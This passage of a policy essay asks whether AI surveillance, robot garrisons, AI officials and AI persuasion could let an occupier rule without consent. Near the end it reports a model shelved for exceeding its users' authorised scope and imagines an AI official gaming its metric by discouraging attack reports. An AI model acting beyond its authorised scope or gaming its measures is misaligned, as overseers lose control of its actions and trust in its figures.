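Other kinds of text have the same defect. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one version of a language program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. The program learns what a word means from the words that appear near it. The two versions learned very different associations for ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action. If a government used the Baidu Baike version to study public opinion, the results would partly reflect its own propaganda.

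Yang's experiment measured censorship, which is easier than reading a population's mood, so applying its results to the harder task is an inference. A commenter on Farrell's essay raised the more basic objection that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, and that its local officials and informers have told it enough. That seems fair for a government with millions of loyal members spread across every town, but a foreign army has no such network and would depend much more on the software.

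Private conversations may be more honest than public posts, so a model that could listen to every phone call might avoid some of the problem, at least until people learned of it. Careful surveys can also help. In Afghanistan, Lyall, Blair and Imai asked some villagers about a policy, asked others about the same policy after telling them that the Taliban supported it, and compared the answers. The averages showed how people felt about the Taliban without any single villager having to reveal a view of them. The method needs no AI, and because it works by keeping individual views hidden, it cannot produce a list of suspects.

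Even accurate information about people's opinions may not predict what they will do. Many of the Afghan commanders who surrendered in 2021 probably did not know they would until their neighbours gave up. Iran's government had installed cameras that used AI to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras gave it no way to control the protests of January 2026 without shooting. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, and the government put them down with live ammunition, possibly killing more than 30,000.

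### What insurgents gain from cheap AI

Meserole's other future has partly come about, though so far insurgents have gained more from cheap drones than from AI. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, disabling some of the surveillance Israel relied on. Syrian rebels used home-made attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, although his army was already crumbling and his allies were busy elsewhere.

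Insurgents need AI less than an occupier does to find their enemies, because soldiers wear uniforms and live on visible bases. But insurgents do want to know who is informing on them and who has secretly joined the police, and software can help with that. After the disputed election in Belarus in 2020, an activist showed that facial recognition could identify masked riot policemen. The next year a group called the Cyber Partisans hacked the interior ministry and copied its passport database. Neither was an insurgent in the ordinary sense, but an insurgent could do the same. As with the Afghan payroll records, the more complete an occupier's files are, the more useful they would be to whoever gets hold of them.

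Phones have also made it easier to inform on an occupier. In March 2022 the Ukrainian government launched a chatbot that let people report Russian troops and vehicles, and it received several hundred thousand reports. It works like the American telephone tip line, except that people use it against the occupier, which helps explain why Russian soldiers search phones so thoroughly.

Weapons that find their own targets could matter more. Both armies in Ukraine now use some drones that software can steer over the last stretch to the target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Once such software is cheap, insurgents will probably get it too. A bomber could then strike from several kilometres away instead of exposing himself beside a road, though he would still have to hide the drone from his neighbours.

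## Could AI officials and robot forces govern without local consent?

An occupier that knew every insurgent's name would still need people to arrest them and to run their towns afterwards. The United States had too few soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan to do both jobs itself, so it relied on local governments that could not keep control of their countries. Machines that could patrol streets and do the work of officials would make an occupier less dependent on its own soldiers and on local governments.

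### What the machines could take over

A foreign army would have needed about 2.8 million people to keep 560,000 soldiers and police in Afghanistan, the number usually recommended for its population, because soldiers have to go home between tours. Robots would need only charging and repair. If each could patrol for 16 hours a day, twice as long as a soldier, 280,000 robots would do the same work. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, they would cost $14 billion, and replacing a fifth of them every year would cost $2.8 billion. The United States was spending roughly $1 million a year on each soldier in Afghanistan, or about $100 billion a year for the 100,000 there at the peak.

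No army has robots that can do this, and the unmanned machines used in the two wars needed many people to run them. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. The number of people an occupier would save by using robots therefore depends on how many robots each person can look after. A force of 280,000 robots would still need 280,000 people if each person looked after one, although many of them could work outside the occupied country. It would need 2,800 people if each looked after a hundred.

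In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Gartzke argues that the labour cost of occupation helped to end European colonialism. Bombers and submarines cannot control a crowd, so powerful states found it cheaper to let local dictators govern. He thinks cheap ground robots could "revitalise occupation" by doing patrols and other routine work at a much lower cost than reliable human occupiers.

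AI officials might also replace the corrupt local partner. Software has no relatives to appoint or militia commanders to placate, so it would lack a human partner's reasons for resisting reform. Even simple technology curbed some corruption in Afghanistan. In 2009 the government began paying some policemen in Wardak province through their mobile phones. Several thought they had received a rise, because their superiors had been keeping about a third of their wages, as Dan Rice and Guy Filippelli recounted in *One Cell Phone at a Time* (2010). During the 2010 parliamentary election, Michael Callen and James Long told officials at randomly chosen polling centres that researchers would photograph the results. They reported in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) that this cut the theft of election materials by about 60 per cent, and the votes recorded for candidates with friends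 among the officials by about 25 per cent.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, described a much more ambitious version in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He imagined what AI advisers could have done about Covid-19. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the first cases. An AI that read all the conflicting reports could have told the national leadership what was happening, and told the local officials what the country as a whole needed from them. American generals had a similar problem with Afghan commanders who reported nonexistent soldiers.

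Robots would also be immune to some of the pressures that broke the local armies. A robot garrison would not surrender because the next district had, or refuse orders as an Iraqi battalion did in 2004 when told to fight other Iraqis. Empires often policed one people with recruits from another to reduce the risk of such refusals.

Voters at home might then tolerate an occupation for much longer. In the earlier example, a president lost 1 for each further year of war and 10 if Kabul fell. If robots reduced the yearly loss to 0.1, the losses from staying would take a century to equal the loss from leaving. But low casualties gave the United States no reason to stay in Afghanistan, even though they made staying easier, and it left when hardly any Americans were dying there.

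### What occupiers have automated so far

Israel's rule over the West Bank probably comes closest to an automated occupation. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli army had put remote-controlled guns over a refugee camp and a checkpoint in Hebron. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the target, but a soldier decides whether to shoot.

Hebron also has something like an AI official. *Automated Apartheid* (Amnesty International, 2023) describes a facial recognition system called Red Wolf, which scans Palestinians at checkpoints and compares them with a database. If it finds no record of someone, soldiers can refuse to let him through, even if he lives on the other side. This is a basic form of administration, since a permit office also decides who may go where, and it works without the consent of the people it sorts. But hundreds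 of Israeli soldiers still guard the part of the city with these checkpoints, where roughly 35,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live, so automation has not yet replaced the large force.

Ground robots have achieved more in conventional war. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and several prisoners using only drones and ground robots. That operation was impressive but brief. An occupation force has to return to the same streets every day for years, search houses without killing the families in them, and distinguish a wedding party from an ambush.

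Albania, which is not under occupation, has tried using an AI official to fight corruption. In September 2025 its prime minister announced that an AI system called Diella would take charge of public procurement, so that nobody could win contracts through bribery. That December a court put two directors of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates that an AI system can prevent corruption only if the people who control it are not corrupt.

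Rice and Filippelli wrote that an Afghan police commander, angry at losing his cut of his men's pay, ordered them to hand over their SIM cards and tried to collect the money himself. The later American-funded payroll system was far more elaborate, but its attendance figures were no more believable.

### Whom would insurgents attack instead?

Gartzke expects robot armies to make wars more frequent and less decisive. He reasons that fighting settles a dispute partly by showing how much each side is willing to lose. Sending soldiers shows that a government cares about the outcome, but sending only machines doesn't show the same commitment. Its enemies may suspect that it went to war only because few of its own people were at risk, and that it would give up if they began to die.

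Insurgents cannot kill many of the occupier's people on the battlefield, because few are there. Destroying robots does little, since the occupier will replace them. Insurgents then have to give in or attack somebody else, such as the occupier's leaders, its allies or its civilians at home. Gartzke points to Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu in 1993 helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw. He thinks some disputes would end in concessions instead, because people who do not care much about the outcome will see no point in fighting machines.

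American drone strikes in Pakistan are a partial test. In *The Drawbacks of Drones*, Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh found that the strikes did not increase the total number of terrorist attacks, but shifted some of them to cities and civilian targets. They argued that militants fled to cities, where guarded targets were too hard to reach. This explanation does not involve militants testing American resolve, and most of the victims were Pakistanis. A 2016 study of the same campaign by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found that terrorist attacks became less frequent and less deadly where the drones struck.

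There was also at least one attempt to attack civilians in the United States. Faisal Shahzad, who had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, left a car bomb in Times Square in New York in May 2010, but it failed to explode. When the judge asked about the children he might have killed, he answered that American drones did not see children either. But the Afghan Taliban, who fought the United States for two decades, never attacked its territory. Gartzke could fairly reply that they had no need to, because there were plenty of American soldiers to attack nearby.

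Killing an occupier's civilians might not make it leave. The attacks of September 2001 made Americans so determined that they fought in Afghanistan for twenty years. Bombing the occupier's cities would give its voters a stake in the war that they previously lacked, so insurgents would probably attack people nearby instead, including the technicians who repair the robots and the local people who still work with the occupier.

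The occupier may attack civilians too. Gartzke's precedent is the Second World War, when Britain and the United States built bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. When they could not hit factories accurately and the enemy did not give in, they moved on to burning cities. A modern occupier can aim much better, but if people still refuse to do what it wants after losing every fight with its machines, it could be tempted to hurt them until they comply.

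### What would an AI official need to know?

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, so more capable weapons would not have solved the problem. He is right about the capacity to win battles, but less clearly right about police work, since the Americans never had enough people to guard most Afghan villages. Robots might supply that missing capacity. Most of his essay concerns wars between advanced armies, in which each side counters the other's inventions, as both have in Ukraine by using jamming and netting against drones.

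The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes a more specific objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He treats AI as a prediction machine, which fills in missing information from information it already has. Prediction is useful only with good data and judgement about which outcomes are worth having. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

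Companies have plenty of data and fairly settled goals because laws, standards and contracts make business predictable. War destroys much of this predictability, because records burn, people lie, the enemy adapts, and politicians disagree about what the war is for. Lindsay concludes that AI will do best in military work that most resembles office work, such as logistics, personnel and administration. But he is describing the administration of an army that already has rules and records. AI officials would have neither to work with in a village that has fought off tax collectors for generations.

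The table applies his test to some of the jobs an occupier would have to do.

| Task | What the AI would have to know | Where it could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge duty at a border crossing | What each lorry is carrying | Scanners and cameras |
| Pay the police | Who exists and came to work | Fingerprint readers, if nobody tampers with them |
| Settle a land dispute | Who has farmed the field, and what both families would accept | Neighbours and elders |
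| Choose a police chief | Whom the district would obey | People in the district |

An occupier could automate the first task with little help. The last two depend on people who may have good reasons to mislead it, as Afghan strongmen misled the Americans about who was a Talib. Better software can compare more accounts and catch more contradictions, but if everyone in a valley tells the same lie, there is no conflicting account to compare it with.

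Many Afghans took their disputes to Taliban courts because the rulings were quick and the republic's judges often wanted bribes. An AI court could also be quick and honest, and some villagers would surely use it even if they disliked the foreigners who ran it. The Taliban's rulings counted, though, because armed men who lived nearby enforced them and because the judges applied a religious law that both sides in a dispute recognised. Robots could enforce an AI court's rulings, but they could not make villagers respect the law it applied.

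Software also needs repair when the world differs from what its designers expected. Lindsay recalls that David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme, argued that nobody could trust such a system because nobody could test it in a real nuclear attack. Ordinary military software became reliable only because people fixed it in use, and soldiers in Vietnam had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. An occupation lasts for years, which would leave time for repairs, but each repair needs somebody who understands why the system failed in that district. The occupier would therefore still need the people whom the machines were supposed to replace.

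Parts of Lindsay's argument are dated. He wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared and dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction. If AI becomes able to do nearly all intellectual work, it will be able to do most of what he calls judgement, including the debugging. But witnesses could still lie to it, and its abilities would not settle what an occupation is for.

### Can AI talk people into obeying?

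An occupier would need far fewer robots if AI could persuade people to accept the occupation. The evidence that AI can change minds is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them about British political questions, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, argued about it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved them by about 8 points, even with paid preparation and cash prizes.

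Coaching the debaters did not close the gap between them and the AI, but limiting the AI to a person's brevity and writing speed closed it, which suggests that the AI's advantage was the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, or 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number of accurate claims, which would help an occupier with a weak case.

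In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action costs them less than a pound.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. An occupier could have AI talk to people every day, but nobody has tested this. Shulman worries about AI companions that are always with someone and shape what he reads and whom he trusts, and thinks governments such as North Korea's might use them to strengthen loyalty. But North Korea already controls what its people can read,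 while a foreign army would have to compete with relatives, preachers and probably the insurgents' own AI.

Weisiger expects AI propaganda to backfire under occupation. If people suspect that a message comes from the enemy's AI, they will distrust it, and some will turn against whatever it recommends, even when the message is true. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, provide some evidence for the distrust. They showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI can have motives of its own and may present information selectively. The warning cut the persuasive effect of later conversations with AI by about half. It worked about as well when it didn't say which side the AI would take.

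This supports a milder version of Weisiger's claim. Suspicion weakened the AI's persuasion, but on average the warned participants still moved towards its position. However, their country had not been invaded, and the AI was arguing about topics like housing policy. An insurgent could issue a much harsher warning and point to the soldiers or robots outside as evidence that the AI had a motive. People would also find it easier to check an occupier's claims about their own electricity supply than a stranger's claims about zoning.

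Persuading people is also not enough to make a government legitimate. An Afghan who accepted the republic's right to rule might have had to send his son into its army or report a neighbour who could have him killed, and to keep doing so when the government was losing. The experiments measured only whether people agreed with a statement on a screen, which is very little evidence that they would take such risks for a government an AI had recommended. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas someone who hates the occupier can end the conversation.

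### Would the machines do as they were told?

Replacing a local partner with AI removes the conflict of interest only if the AI reliably does what the occupier wants. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI caught the problem before release, and one model's failures cannot show how later models will behave. Still, an AI official with power over arrests could do a lot of damage by going slightly beyond its instructions.

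An AI official could also follow its instructions too literally. If an occupier judged it by the number of reported attacks, it might discourage people from reporting attacks because that was easier than preventing them. Human officials do this too, but a colonel who does it distorts the figures for one district, while software that runs every district would make the same mistake in all of them at once. Fear would not spread among robots, but a single bad update or successful hack might stop all of them at the same time.

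Insurgents would certainly look for such a weakness. In 2009 American officials admitted that Iraqi militants had used a $26 program to watch unencrypted live video from Predator drones. The militants could not steer the drones, but insurgents facing an army of robots would have much more to gain from trying to take control of them.

Shulman, speaking about domestic coups, worries about the opposite danger, that machines will obey too well. Democracies survive partly because soldiers and police might refuse to help overthrow them, and replacing those people with AI removes that protection. He wants AI forces that would reject illegal orders and resist illegal reprogramming, under rules that a large cross-party majority has approved. He accepts that this is very hard to arrange.

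An occupation force built this way would refuse to shoot hostages or expel a town's residents if the law forbade it. It would be more humane than most occupying armies have been, but it would have fewer ways to frighten people into obedience. A government that wanted an army without these limits would have to build machines that obey any order, and it could not be sure they would be used only abroad. Gartzke points out that machines that make it cheaper to control foreigners also make it cheaper to control citizens at home. Voters may not want to pay for an army that could be used against them.

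### Does an occupier that only wants the mine need consent?

An occupier may not want anything from the population, though much of the case against robot rule assumes that it does. If it wants a country's lithium, and robots can dig it up, load it and guard it, the occupier needs neither workers nor taxpayers, and it may not care whether anyone believes in its right to be there. On this view, popular governments have been strong because armies and economies needed many willing people, and they will lose that advantage as machines take over the work.

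Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion. A mugger who demands a wallet is coercing his victim, who still decides whether to hand it over. A mugger who knocks the victim out and takes the wallet doesn't need him to decide anything, which makes it conquest. Governing a country is mostly coercion, while seizing a mine is conquest.

Guarding particular sites and routes also takes far fewer robots. A square site five kilometres across has a 20-kilometre boundary, so placing a robot every 50 metres would take 400 machines. A 1,000-kilometre pipeline or railway would take 20,000 at the same spacing. Even with several times as many in reserve, the total would be well below the 280,000 in the earlier example for policing all of Afghanistan.

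The reply is that insurgents choose what to attack. Instead of storming a lithium mine, they can blow up the railway, poison the water or shoot down the drones that bring in spare parts. Over time, they can make the lithium cost more than it is worth. On this view, no practical number of robots can protect the mine and its supply lines from a truly hostile population, so the occupier has to win some acceptance from the people, kill them or drive them out.

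Iraq's oil industry offers evidence both for and against the idea that an occupier can govern without local consent. In March 2003 Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that Iraq could finance its own reconstruction, and relatively soon. By early 2008 the Institute for the Analysis of Global Security, an American think tank, had counted more than 460 attacks on Iraqi pipelines, oil installations and oil workers. Sabotage kept the northern export pipeline mostly shut for four years. In 2007 work began on a strip with ditches, fences and guard posts to protect the pipelines between Kirkuk and the refinery at Baiji, and attacks there fell sharply. Violence was falling across Iraq at the time, so the fence does not explain the whole drop. But it does suggest that an occupier can protect a narrow strip of land among people who have not accepted its rule, and robots would make that cheaper.

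A country that wants only minerals also has less reason to invade. It can usually buy them, or threaten the government to get them at a discount, as the United States has done to get oil deals from Venezuela. If the owners can wreck the mine before they lose it, a bargain will be better for both sides than a war.

| What the occupier wants | What robots and AI could do alone | What people could still withhold |
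| --- | --- | --- |
| To keep the country disarmed | Watch for weapons and destroy them | Very little |
| Minerals or oil | Dig, guard and transport them | Safe roads, pipelines and power lines |
| Income from a working economy | Track payments and collect taxes | Skilled work and honest effort |
| An elected government that lasts | Register voters and pay officials | Votes, and loyalty when the government is in danger |

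The United States wanted the outcome in the last row, where machines help least. A government that needs foreign robots to protect it from its own voters is not what Bush promised the Iraqis. If AI did so much of the work that the occupier no longer needed anything people could withhold, the third row would come to resemble the second. The last row would not change, because there the occupier wants the people's consent itself.

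The occupier's willingness to use mass violence matters as much as its aim. The claim that a hostile population can always deny an occupier its mine does not hold if the occupier kills or expels everyone nearby. Conquerors have done this many times without robots. Machines would remove whatever restraint comes from needing people to carry out the violence, though that restraint has often been weak. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his roughly 500 men to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any older men in the battalion who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen men stepped forward, according to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day.

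An occupier could also rule by fear without committing massacres, and such rule can amount to political control. China's rule in Xinjiang is the nearest modern model, and it took an enormous number of police and officials. Few foreign powers could find that many loyal people who spoke the language. AI that could listen in every home and robots that could make arrests might do much of the work of those police and officials, if the occupier were willing to lock people up on very little evidence.
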